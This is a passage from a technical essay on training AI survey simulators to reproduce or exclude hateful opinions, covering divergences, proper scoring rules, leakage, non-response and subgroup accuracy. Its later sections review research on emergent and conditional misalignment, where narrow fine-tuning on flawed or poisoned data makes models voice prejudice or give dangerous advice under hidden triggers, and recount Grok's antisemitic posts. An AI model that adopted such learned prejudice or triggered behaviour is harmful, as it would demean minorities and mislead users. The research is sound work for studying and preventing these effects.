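The target gives incorrect proofs no probability, so every incorrect attempt is leakage. Leakage was 38% with forward KL and 28% with the setting near reverse KL. But the model trained near reverse KL solved 13 fewer of the 200 problems in 256 attempts, and its proofs drew on a narrower range of earlier theorems. On one problem the researchers examined closely, the model trained with GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times.

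The trade-off is real, but leakage stays well above zero at both ends of the range. The forward KL result is also not quite a test of forward KL alone, because the researchers limited the weight of any single proof to keep training stable. They acknowledge that weaker adherence to a constraint could be more worrying when developers use such methods to enforce rules on a model's behaviour.

Some of this carries over to opinions. When a chatbot is trained on free-text replies, losses near reverse KL should reduce hateful answers, but also unusual ones, such as religious objections that stop well short of calling for a ban. The formula that separates leakage from other errors applies to opinions unchanged.

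The measure of success doesn't carry over to survey answers, though. A model that finds a correct proof once in 256 attempts has succeeded, because a mathematician needs only one. Survey answers have to appear in the right proportions, so if a quarter of people accept such marriages, a model that says "accept" once in 256 replies has failed. Solving more problems therefore doesn't show that a model keeps the right ratios between permitted answers. Lean also checks proofs reliably, whereas classifiers make many mistakes about hateful opinions. Finally, the survey question has only five answers, so a model can match its target far more closely than it can match a distribution over proofs, and the direction of KL should matter less.

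Researchers also disagree about how much of the lost variety to blame on reverse KL. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats it as the main cause and replaces it with an approximation to forward KL. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also consider the divergence a key factor that has been neglected. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* argues that maximizing average reward is enough to make a model settle on a few outcomes. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, found that naive use of either forward or reverse KL fails, and that their corrected objective works with both. In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty helps define the target distribution as well as how the model reaches it. A developer who specifies the target directly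 as a list of survey shares avoids the penalty's effect on the target.

### Weighting the loss by harm

Suppose a developer wants to train on the real survey, but thinks it is worse for the model to overstate support for a ban than to understate it. An obvious idea is to give E less weight in the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_w(Q) = -\sum_y w(y)\,P(y)\ln Q(y)$$

To find the minimum when the shares must sum to 1, set $w(y)P(y)/Q(y)$ equal to the same constant for every answer. This gives

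$$Q(y) = \frac{w(y)\,P(y)}{\sum_{z} w(z)\,P(z)}$$

If $w$ is 0.2 for E and 1 for everything else, the best possible model gives E a share of $0.02/0.92$, or 2.2%. E's share of the training data is still 10%, so someone who inspects only the data would not see that the weight has changed the target. A fixed multiplier of 1.61 would produce the same exponential reweighting, with the same weakness against popular prejudice.

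Weighting the loss can also give a rare view too much probability. Engineers often give rare categories extra weight so that a model doesn't underpredict them. If a developer gave E a weight of 5, the model would learn to call for a ban 36% of the time. Kruszewski and colleagues recommend being open about the choice of target, and developers who use weights should publish them too, so that readers can recover the survey shares.

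Statisticians have a name for the property that the weighted loss lacks. A scoring rule assigns a loss $\ell(Q,y)$ to a predicted distribution $Q$ when the actual answer is $y$. As Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, define it, the rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest average loss:

$$\sum_y P(y)\,\ell(Q,y) \;\ge\; \sum_y P(y)\,\ell(P,y) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

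A loss function is strictly proper if a model minimizes its expected loss only by predicting the survey's actual distribution of answers. Ordinary cross-entropy is strictly proper, as is the Brier score, which uses squared differences. Cross-entropy with unequal weights on the answers isn't even proper, because a model can lower its loss by predicting a distribution that differs from the survey's.

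A developer can penalize overstatement without changing the optimum by adding a term that applies only above the true share:

$$L(Q) = -\sum_y P(y)\ln Q(y) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q(E)-P(E)\big)$$

Cross-entropy is lowest when $Q$ equals $P$, and the added term is zero there and never negative. The added term therefore changes only the penalty for errors and leaves the minimum at the true distribution, with E at 10%.

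| Model's share for E (true share 10%) | Cross-entropy above its minimum | With the penalty, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 0.011 | 0.061 |

Without the penalty, understating E by five points increases the loss almost twice as much as overstating it by five. Ordinary training therefore pushes an unsure model slightly towards overstating prejudice. Buchweitz and colleagues show that such asymmetries are common in proper losses and can change which forecaster looks best. One forecaster of Covid-19 deaths ranked sixth by logarithmic loss but second by another proper loss.

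The guarantee depends on knowing the true share. Suppose a model makes one prediction for many similar groups in which 10% support a ban, and pollsters interviewed 100 people in each. The measured shares will scatter around 10%, and the penalty applies whenever the prediction is above a group's measured share, even if it is below the true share. With $\lambda = 1$, the prediction that minimizes the loss falls to about 8%. This penalty is safest with large samples or a small $\lambda$.

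Other penalties don't use the survey share. In *Minimal Superior Penalties*, Ahmadian (2026) adds a fixed penalty whenever a model's most probable answer is wrong, and shows that the score remains strictly proper if a fixed rule breaks ties. But this would have little effect on the probability of E, because E would seldom be the most probable answer to the marriage question.

A more useful approach starts from a result that Mark Schervish published in 1989. As *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains, every proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted average of simpler losses, each of which sets a different relative cost for false alarms and misses. If the true share of E is $p$ and the model gives $q$, the extra loss is

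$$\int_p^q (c-p)\,v(c)\,dc$$

where $v(c)$ is the weight at each threshold $c$ between 0 and 1. The integral is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, as long as $v$ is positive. If $v$ is four times as large above 10% as below it, then overstating a true share of 10% by five points costs four times as much as understating it by five. The developer can calculate this loss from individual answers, without knowing $p$. However, the threshold is the same for every question. Where 60% of people hold a prejudiced view, moderate errors in both directions fall in the heavily weighted region and the asymmetry disappears. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) extends the idea to quantities on a continuous scale, with a setting that determines which tail matters more.

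Training on individual answers also causes a problem for Wasserstein distance. The distance is lowest at the true distribution when the target is a full set of survey shares. But when the target is one respondent's answer at a time, the loss is the average number of steps between that person's answer and the model's, and a model minimizes it by always giving the median answer. In the marriage example, the model would answer "accept" every time. The ranked probability score avoids this by squaring the differences between cumulative shares. Like Wasserstein distance, it takes account of the order of the answers, but it is also strictly proper, so a model trained on individual answers would still learn that one person in ten wants a ban.

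## Measuring accuracy against a target that has been cut

A developer who has removed or capped some answers can compare the trained model with the real population or with the cut target, but either comparison is misleading by itself.

Suppose a model matches the rescaled marriage answers exactly and never calls for a ban. Its total variation distance from the real population is 0.10 and its $KL(P\|Q)$ is infinite, so it looks inaccurate even though it does exactly what the developer wanted. Against the rescaled target, its error is zero. But a model that matched its target would also have zero error if the developer had removed 60% of the public's answers instead of 10%, so a reader can't tell from that score alone how much was removed.

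### Splitting the error into its parts

Forward KL from the cut target splits into leakage and errors among the permitted answers, and $KL(P\|Q)$, the divergence from the real population, splits in much the same way. Let $\ell$ be the leakage, and write $P_H$ and $Q_H$ for people's and the model's shares within the excluded set, rescaled to 100%. As before, $h$ is the excluded share, and $R$ and $Q_A$ are the rescaled shares of the permitted answers. For an excluded answer, $P(y) = h\,P_H(y)$ and $Q(y) = \ell\,Q_H(y)$, so

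$$\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} = \ln\frac{h}{\ell} + \ln\frac{P_H(y)}{Q_H(y)}$$

Permitted answers work the same way, with $1-h$ and $1-\ell$. Averaging over everyone's answers gives

$$KL(P\|Q) = \underbrace{h\ln\frac{h}{\ell} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-\ell}}_{\text{excluded set's total share}} + \underbrace{h\,KL(P_H\|Q_H)}_{\text{within the excluded set}} + \underbrace{(1-h)\,KL(R\|Q_A)}_{\text{among permitted answers}}$$

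A model might answer the marriage question 34% "welcome", 28% "accept", 21% "indifferent", 15% "uneasy" and 2% "should be banned". Its divergence from the population is 0.085 nats. The low share for the excluded set E accounts for $0.10\ln(0.10/0.02) + 0.90\ln(0.90/0.98) = 0.084$ of this, and the permitted answers contribute the other 0.001. E contains only one answer, so there is no error within it. The table compares this model with two others.

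| Model's shares for A, B, C, D, E (%) | KL from the population | From the share of E | From the permitted answers | KL from the rescaled target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34, 28, 21, 15, 2 | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 45, 26, 12, 7, 10 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.085 | 0.200 |
| 33.3, 27.8, 22.2, 16.7, 0 | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0 |

The models in the top two rows have the same overall score but make different errors. The first rarely calls for a ban and otherwise represents the public very well. The second calls for a ban as often as the public does, but gives "uneasy" less than half its real share. The rescaled target separates the two models, but readers can't tell from the score of 0.021 alone that the error in the top row is nearly all leakage ($-\ln 0.98 = 0.020$).

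The split also depends on which answers the developer excludes. If the excluded set contains both D and E, the 0.085 for the model in the top row divides into 0.020 for the set's total share, 0.065 within the set, and less than 0.001 among the permitted answers. The main fault is then that the model understates how hostile the hostile respondents are. Among people who chose D or E, 60% chose "uneasy", compared with 88% for the model.

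The error in the excluded set's share is positive whether the model gives E too often or too rarely, so anyone who publishes it should also report $h$ and $\ell$ or use a signed measure such as the desirability gap.

### Scoring only part of a distribution

Economists met this problem in finance, where a bank may care much more about the chance of a large loss than about ordinary days. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011) point out in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* that scoring a forecast only on the outcomes that matter, and giving the rest a weight of zero, favours forecasts that put too much probability on those outcomes.

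The 2008 working paper *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* demonstrated the problem. It drew 10,000 series of 2,000 observations from a normal distribution, and scored the correct forecast against a rival that made extreme losses too likely. When it counted only the extreme losses, the wrong forecast almost always had the better average score. Surveys have the same problem. If a researcher scores a model by average log probability and skips the people who chose E, a model that never gives E scores 0.095 nats higher than one that matches the public exactly.

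Diks and colleagues proposed two replacements. Let $A$ be the set of outcomes of interest, here the permitted answers, and $Q(A)$ the total probability that the model gives them. For a person who answered $y$, the conditional likelihood score is

$$S_{\text{cond}} = \begin{cases} \ln\dfrac{Q(y)}{Q(A)} & \text{if } y \text{ is permitted}\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the censored likelihood score is

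$$S_{\text{cens}} = \begin{cases} \ln Q(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is permitted}\\ \ln\big(1-Q(A)\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The conditional score rescales the model's probabilities for the permitted answers to sum to 1 before scoring them. The censored score merges all the excluded answers into one and then scores the model normally. Higher is better for both. In the formula for KL, the average loss on the conditional score is the error among permitted answers, and the average loss on the censored score is that error plus the error in the excluded set's total share. With D and E both excluded, the model in the top row of the table loses less than 0.001 on the conditional score and 0.021 on the censored one. Neither figure includes the 0.065 of error within the excluded set.

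The conditional score has a serious flaw, because a model that called for a ban 90% of the time would get a perfect score if it divided the other 10% in the right proportions. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) proves that such scores determine the shares only up to a common factor, and that adding a proper score for whether an answer falls in the region removes the ambiguity. With logarithmic scores, the sum of the two is exactly the censored score.

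Later work mostly favours censoring. An example in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) shows why it can matter. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the numbers are one, four and one, while Pam believes they are two, one and three. Pam's beliefs have the lower KL divergence from the truth because she is right about blue, but Jim is right about his chance of winning. After merging orange and blue, Jim's error is zero and Pam's is 0.07. Similarly, a charity that only needs to know how many people want a ban doesn't need to know how the other answers are divided.

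The same paper extends censoring to other proper scores, including ones for ordered scales. Gneiting and Ranjan had proposed a weighted version of the ranked probability score for such scales in 2011, in which the researcher chooses how much each point on the scale counts. Giving no weight to the boundary between "uneasy" and "should be banned" makes the score ignore the difference between them. For the model in the top row of the table, the sum of squared gaps between cumulative shares then falls from 0.0193 to 0.0129. This works when the excluded answers are all at one end of the scale. If they are at both ends, the weighted score still depends on how many people are at each end, and de Punder and colleagues offer a censored version that doesn't.

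The suitable score depends on what the model is for. The censored score suits a model that a developer keeps behind a filter and uses to estimate $h$ for new questions, because such a model must predict how common the excluded opinions are. The score can't test whether the model confuses one hateful answer with another. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) explains the reason for medical forecasts, where a censored score identifies only what the censoring leaves visible.

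For a public chatbot, the conditional score is better, as long as the developer also reports leakage. The censored score would be infinitely bad for a chatbot that never gives E, so it is useless for checking a model that is supposed to avoid E. A developer with a 2% cap can compare leakage with 2% rather than the public's 10%.

### People and models that don't answer

A researcher who drops refusals and "don't know" answers from a survey, and calculates shares from the rest, has truncated and rescaled the target before anyone considers whether an answer is harmful. Suppose pollsters interview 1,000 people about the marriages, 120 don't answer, and 88 choose E, a ban. Excluding E removes 10% of those who answered, but 8.8% of those interviewed. If half of the people who didn't answer privately want a ban, the true share of those interviewed who want one is 14.8%.

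Published tables can also hide rare opinions. In its survey on artificial intelligence, Pew Research Center (2026) prints an asterisk for any share below 0.5%. If a developer reads the asterisk as zero, $KL(Q\|P)$ becomes infinite for any model that ever gives that opinion. Pew also combines people who skipped a question online with those who refused or said they didn't know by telephone, unless the question offered "not sure" as an option.

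Benchmarks treat missing answers differently. OpinionQA leaves refusals out of the main comparison, while SubPOP keeps "Refused" as an answer for the model to predict. GlobalOpinionQA includes "DK/Refused" as an option in at least some questions, such as one about Germany's influence in the European Union, reprinted in *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* excludes respondents only from the questions where their answers are missing, so that excluding them doesn't change the sample's opinions on other questions.

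The way a study treats models that don't answer can be more damaging. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with the European Social Survey, and its main analysis leaves out every question that at least one model refused completely. One of these questions was how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work, which also had the second-highest rate of human non-response, at 13.2%. Leaving out such questions keeps the remaining comparisons fair, but it removes a question that measures prejudice, so the models' average score doesn't reflect how they would handle it.

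*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) excludes model replies that don't match any option, and requires at least 10% of the human and simulated answers to a question to be valid. All the questions passed, but with a limit that low, a model could refuse nine times in ten and still get a score. One of the study's tests also had to leave out a question on how often people cycle, because every simulated respondent answered "Never" and the calculation needs some variation. This removed an obvious failure from that test.

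Dropping refusals is especially risky in experiments. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reports that models' rates of missing answers changed with the information in the prompt. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to answer in most conditions about fracking, while Claude 3 Haiku did so in conditions about a different technology. If a model refuses more often after reading a hateful argument than after a neutral one, comparing only the valid answers could make the argument appear to have changed opinions when it affected only which answers were counted.

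A better practice is to count every attempt. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) accounts for all 9,000 scheduled draws: 8,911 were valid, 70 were malformed, 12 failed for technical reasons, five skipped an item, two contained invalid values and none was a refusal. The study didn't repair or repeat any draws. For a model with an excluded set, the count should also separate safety refusals from the "don't know" answers the model gives to imitate real respondents.

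### When the total is right and the groups are wrong

Wu and Bodhwani give an extreme hypothetical example of a model attributing opinions to the wrong groups. A question has two options, and the population consists of two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do, but the model swaps the two percentages. The model and the population are both split 50–50 overall, so the total variation distance between them is zero, but it is 0.6 within each group.

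Testing each group against a cut target doesn't solve this, because the cut removes much of the difference between groups that the test should detect. In the earlier example of groups X and Y, acceptance was almost the same after rescaling, at 85.7% and 89.5%. A model that output "accept" 88% of the time for both groups would be within 2.3 points of each, so it would pass a test of group accuracy without having learned how they differ.

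da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, propose a set of measures for such failures. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the model's answers and each group's real answers. Adaptability compares how far apart the groups are. If $D_M$ and $D_S$ are the median distances between pairs of groups in the model and in the survey, the score is

$$S_{\text{adapt}} = \min\left(\frac{D_M}{D_S}, \frac{D_S}{D_M}\right)$$

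so that halving and doubling the real differences count equally. Structure is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, with negative values counted as zero. It is high if the groups that are most alike in the survey are also most alike in the model. The overall score is the cube root of the product of all three, so one very low score can't be offset by the others.

The evaluation used four questions from the World Values Survey, on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, with up to 687 groups defined by traits such as country, age and education. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, median accuracy was about 0.83, but median structure was only 0.06, and structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 combinations. Training models on Mexican survey answers brought their average for Mexico closer to the real one by 0.038, but the overall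 fidelity score for Mexico fell slightly, by 0.010.

These measures also depend on which version of the survey the model is compared with. If a model reproduced the rescaled answers of groups X and Y perfectly, its adaptability would be 1 against the rescaled survey but 0.08 against the original. Both figures are worth publishing because the gap between them comes from the developer's cut, not from a failure of training.

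Wu and colleagues introduce tail divergence, a measure of how closely a model matches less popular opinions. They remove the most popular answer in the survey, rescale the remaining shares for both people and model, and calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between them. They used it to test a method that has a model generate several viewpoints within each demographic group and then averages the predicted answers. On 28,763 combinations of country and question from GlobalOpinionQA, the method reduced the ordinary Jensen–Shannon distance by 13% to 25% compared with an earlier method, depending on the model. In the tests of Mistral-7B, tail divergence also fell, so the model wasn't just spreading probability at random.

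Tail divergence is a useful check on rare answers, but it doesn't measure prejudice. If 80% of a population holds the hateful view, the measure removes that answer. Because it rescales the remaining answers on both sides, it also ignores their total probability, as the conditional score does. A model that says "welcome" 90% of the time and divides the other 10% in the public's proportions has a tail divergence of zero, although E gets 1.4% instead of 10%. Wu and colleagues also publish the overall distance and the probability of the two most popular answers, either of which would reveal the shortfall.

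They also checked their method on demographic groups, by reconstructing real answers for 79% of the groups from individual survey records. With a small Qwen model, the average distance was 0.211 for whole countries and 0.267 for groups. Some of that difference may be polling noise, since few respondents share the same age band, sex, education, religion and ethnicity. But group errors are also common with much larger samples. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports for Pew Research Center that simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults.

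### What to report

A developer should publish at least six things. The table lists them for the model that gives E 2% of the time, assuming that the developer wanted to remove E, that 880 of 1,000 people answered the survey, and that the developer sampled 1,000 replies from the model.

| Item | Marriage example |
|---|---|
| Excluded set | Answer E, "should be banned", with the full wording of the question |
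| Excluded share | 10% of those who answered, 8.8% of those interviewed |
| Leakage | 2%, against an intended 0% |
| Conditional fidelity | 0.001 nats from the rescaled target, after rescaling the model's permitted answers |
| Subgroup results | The three figures above for each group, and how far apart the groups are |
| Sampling error | About ±2 points on the excluded share and ±0.9 on leakage |

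The conditional fidelity figure needs a baseline, because a model can look accurate without one. Equal shares for the four permitted answers would score 0.031, so 0.001 is very good. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models predicting how much shoppers would buy looked accurate on average quantities, but none matched the full distribution as well as a baseline that ignored differences between experimental conditions.

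Sampling error affects every item except the excluded set. With 792 people giving permitted answers, a survey's shares would differ from the true ones by about 0.002 nats on average, so the example can't show whether the model's ratios are wrong. Finding no hateful answers in 1,000 replies also doesn't show that the model never gives them, because a model that gave them 0.3% of the time would produce that result about one time in twenty.

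Accuracy is hardest to measure for groups within the population. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points for the full sample. For an excluded view held by 10% of people, the margin would be about one point. In a group of 200 respondents it would be about five, so it would be hard to tell from the survey whether 5% or 15% of that group held the view.

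## Whether learning to voice prejudice changes a model's other behaviour

A model's accuracy on survey questions doesn't show what else its training has changed. If a simulator produces answers supporting a marriage ban only in simulated surveys, training it to match the whole distribution of opinions does little harm. But if learning to give hateful survey answers makes a model hateful or dangerous in other settings, that is a strong reason to have models report prejudice without ever voicing it.

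### How narrow training spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. They usually test for it by repeatedly asking a model eight open questions from that study, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another model judge the replies.

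The size of the effect varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. But Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had almost finished learning the task, so stopping training earlier often prevented it. They add that learning the task and becoming misaligned are harder to separate when the training topic is close to the one tested, as prejudice in surveys and prejudice in conversation would be.

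The standard test can also miss prejudice. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before training and $r'$ the rate after it, the score is the rise as a fraction of the largest rise possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The average discrimination score was 0.70 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.33 for Llama-3.3-70B and about zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code raised the discrimination score by 0.18 but produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, so a developer who relied on those questions would have concluded that the training was harmless.

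One explanation is that bad examples strengthen something like a malicious character that models have already learned from ordinary text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that four unrelated domains share a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

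### Harm that the user asked for

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but had users ask for it, for instance to teach a security course. These models showed little of the broad misalignment. This is encouraging for survey simulators, because a prompt that asks for a particular group's answer also supplies an innocent reason for a hateful answer.

However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such framing can hide the problem. They retrained GPT-4.1 on the requested code and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they added a note that the answers were for a class and a legitimate purpose, the rate rose to 7.1%. In their example, a model asked about gender roles replied that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

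Another of their experiments is closer to survey training. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the user in a question was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its replies were misaligned.

Survey data have the same structure if a group's name predicts a hateful answer, just as fish predicted poison. Nigerians, for example, were far more likely than Americans to tell the World Values Survey that they would not want gay neighbours. A model trained to match those response rates might behave normally until a user mentions living in Nigeria, and then give hostile answers on other subjects too. Nobody seems to have tested this, but one could easily do so by asking a trained simulator ordinary questions with and without a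 group's name.

The effect on a model's other behaviour may also depend on what the model already treats as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers. In mathematics, mildly wrong answers led to misalignment in 4% of replies to unrelated questions, and absurdly wrong ones in over 60%. They then taught the model false versions of 12 news events, using one set of training examples from a model told to assert the falsehood and another from a model given a coherent story in which it was true. The story-based examples caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. After training, misalignment was worst where the model's internal activity still represented the true version as true.

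These were facts, not opinions, so any lesson for surveys is a guess. But developers train chatbots to reject bans on intermarriage, and training one to say "I would ban intermarriage" may create a similar conflict. Training it to say "This respondent would ban intermarriage" creates no conflict, because the statement is true of the respondent. If the explanation holds, the wording of the training examples matters as well as the share that give each answer.

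### Tests on opinions

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on a population's survey answers and then checked whether it became more prejudiced elsewhere. The closest is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), which used written opinions instead of survey answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics, with dry, defensible answers that leaned either right or left. The answers named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

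When asked what it thought of Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences. A version trained on the same answers in a chattier style claimed that most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people is genetic. The left-leaning model argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, a judge scored the original model's extremity at 0.09 out of 1 and the right-leaning model's at 0.28. A model trained only on right-coded tastes in music, such as a preference for country, scored 0.65.

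These prompts were leading, and the average effect on ordinary topics was smaller. The right-leaning data moved GPT-4.1's answers by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those of Google's Gemma-3 12B by only 0.04. Training on written opinions changed what GPT-4.1 wrote far more visibly than which survey options it chose. On OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, its partisan score moved only from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

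Unlike these datasets, a survey records the answers of people who disagree. Every answer in the right-leaning data could have come from one person, so the model could learn that person's outlook and apply it to everything. No single outlook fits a population in which 30% welcome intermarriage and 10% want it banned. Training on surveys is therefore probably safer, but not neutral. Even the models that Graham and colleagues trained on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original model.

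Training on harmless examples can also make a model prejudiced. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 harmless examples of choosing by sex, mostly from farming and animal breeding. They then asked the models about gender equality among people. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. The increase was almost entirely confined to that subject, and the rate on the standard eight questions never exceeded 1.8%.

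The main risk from survey training is probably that the model will repeat hateful answers where they don't belong, rather than that it will start praising Nazis. A hateful answer is appropriate in a simulated survey, just as choosing by sex is appropriate with cattle, but the model may carry either habit into other settings. When Bakman and colleagues tested remedies in a parallel experiment on privacy, general safety examples did not reliably help, even at four times the volume of the other training data, but examples of good answers on the affected subject did. A developer would therefore need to add good conversations about the same minorities that the survey covers.

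### Answer letters and written opinions

Jo is apparently the only researcher to have trained a model to match the shares of survey respondents choosing each answer and then looked for side effects. After training Llama-3.2 1B on OpinionQA, Jo asked it eight unrelated questions, including ones on the death penalty and universal healthcare, 100 times each and saw no discernible change in its replies. However, the model did worse on almost all the topics shown from MMLU, which is multiple-choice like OpinionQA, and was less certain of its answers.

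A second copy, trained on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, changed in nearly the opposite way. It improved on MMLU but cut off about a third of its stories early and stopped a joke before the punchline. Jo concludes that the side effects are unpredictable, but they show some pattern, since the model trained on letters got worse at choosing letters and the one trained on brief text wrote more briefly.

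If that pattern is general, training on answer letters should have little effect on how a model converses, and any prejudice it learns would appear first in other multiple-choice tasks. Choosing between two job applicants is one such task, so developers should test decisions like this as well as chat.

The effects of training on letters spread from one survey topic to another. When Jo trained on one topic at a time, such as religion or gender, answers on nearly every other topic also moved closer to the public's. Some of this shift may have little to do with opinions, since just making the untrained model's probabilities more even reduced its average distance to the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17.

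All this is weak evidence that training on letters is safe. The model is tiny, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more prone to emergent misalignment, although Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with size. None of Jo's eight questions was about a minority. The training changes weights that the model also uses for writing, so the method doesn't guarantee that conversation stays the same.

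### Toxic text at the start of training

An experiment on pretraining, the stage at which a model first learns language, suggests that models may benefit from seeing some prejudice. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Olmo-1B on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse. They then tried several ways of making each copy less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on prompts from ToxiGen. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes.

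| | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it became the less toxic of the two after any of the detoxification methods was applied to both. Li and colleagues think this is because a model that sees more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other behaviour. The benefit from steering began to shrink when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data.

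The results have limits. The gain from ordinary fine-tuning was small, and strong steering made the 4chan copy noticeably worse at predicting normal text. The scores come from Perspective, which missed three-quarters of ToxiGen's toxic texts in Hartmann and colleagues' audit, so a low score may only mean that the remaining prejudice is politely worded. The order of training matters too. Li and colleagues exposed the model to hateful text first and corrected it afterwards, whereas a survey simulator usually starts as a well-behaved model and learns the hateful answers last.

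Filtering a model's pretraining data doesn't protect it from the effects of later fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models, including one trained on filtered data and one given extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice. A model that has read about prejudice is probably better at reporting and recognising it, and the greater risk seems to come from what developers later train it to say.

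### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages for much of 8 July 2025. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), it suggested that a user's Jewish-sounding surname explained her supposed views, and it named Hitler when asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem.

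Two sets of instructions were in force that day. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had used Grok's system prompt, the text a chatbot receives before every conversation, to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Then, late on 7 July, a software update accidentally brought back some old instructions. In a later statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed only the old instructions. They described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI says it found by experiment that these lines led Grok to echo hate speech already in a thread.

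The update was live for 16 hours. xAI stopped Grok's text replies, deleted many of the posts and withdrew the "politically incorrect" line. It later removed the old code and published the new system prompt.

By this account, Grok's behaviour changed that week when its instructions changed, and nobody had trained it to be antisemitic. The episode is therefore not an example of emergent misalignment, and it is poor evidence about survey training. But instructions can only bring out what a model is already able to write. Maginative reports that Musk complained the system prompt couldn't solve the problem because there was too much "garbage" in the underlying model.

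Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with a prompt that happened to use two of the three lines xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. With this prompt, the original model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. A version trained on insecure code gave many, even though its training had included a measure that suppressed misalignment under the usual prompts. The same prompt can therefore be harmless or dangerous depending on a model's earlier training. But the test included no hostile thread for the model to imitate, so it doesn't show that GPT-4.1 would have behaved well in Grok's place.

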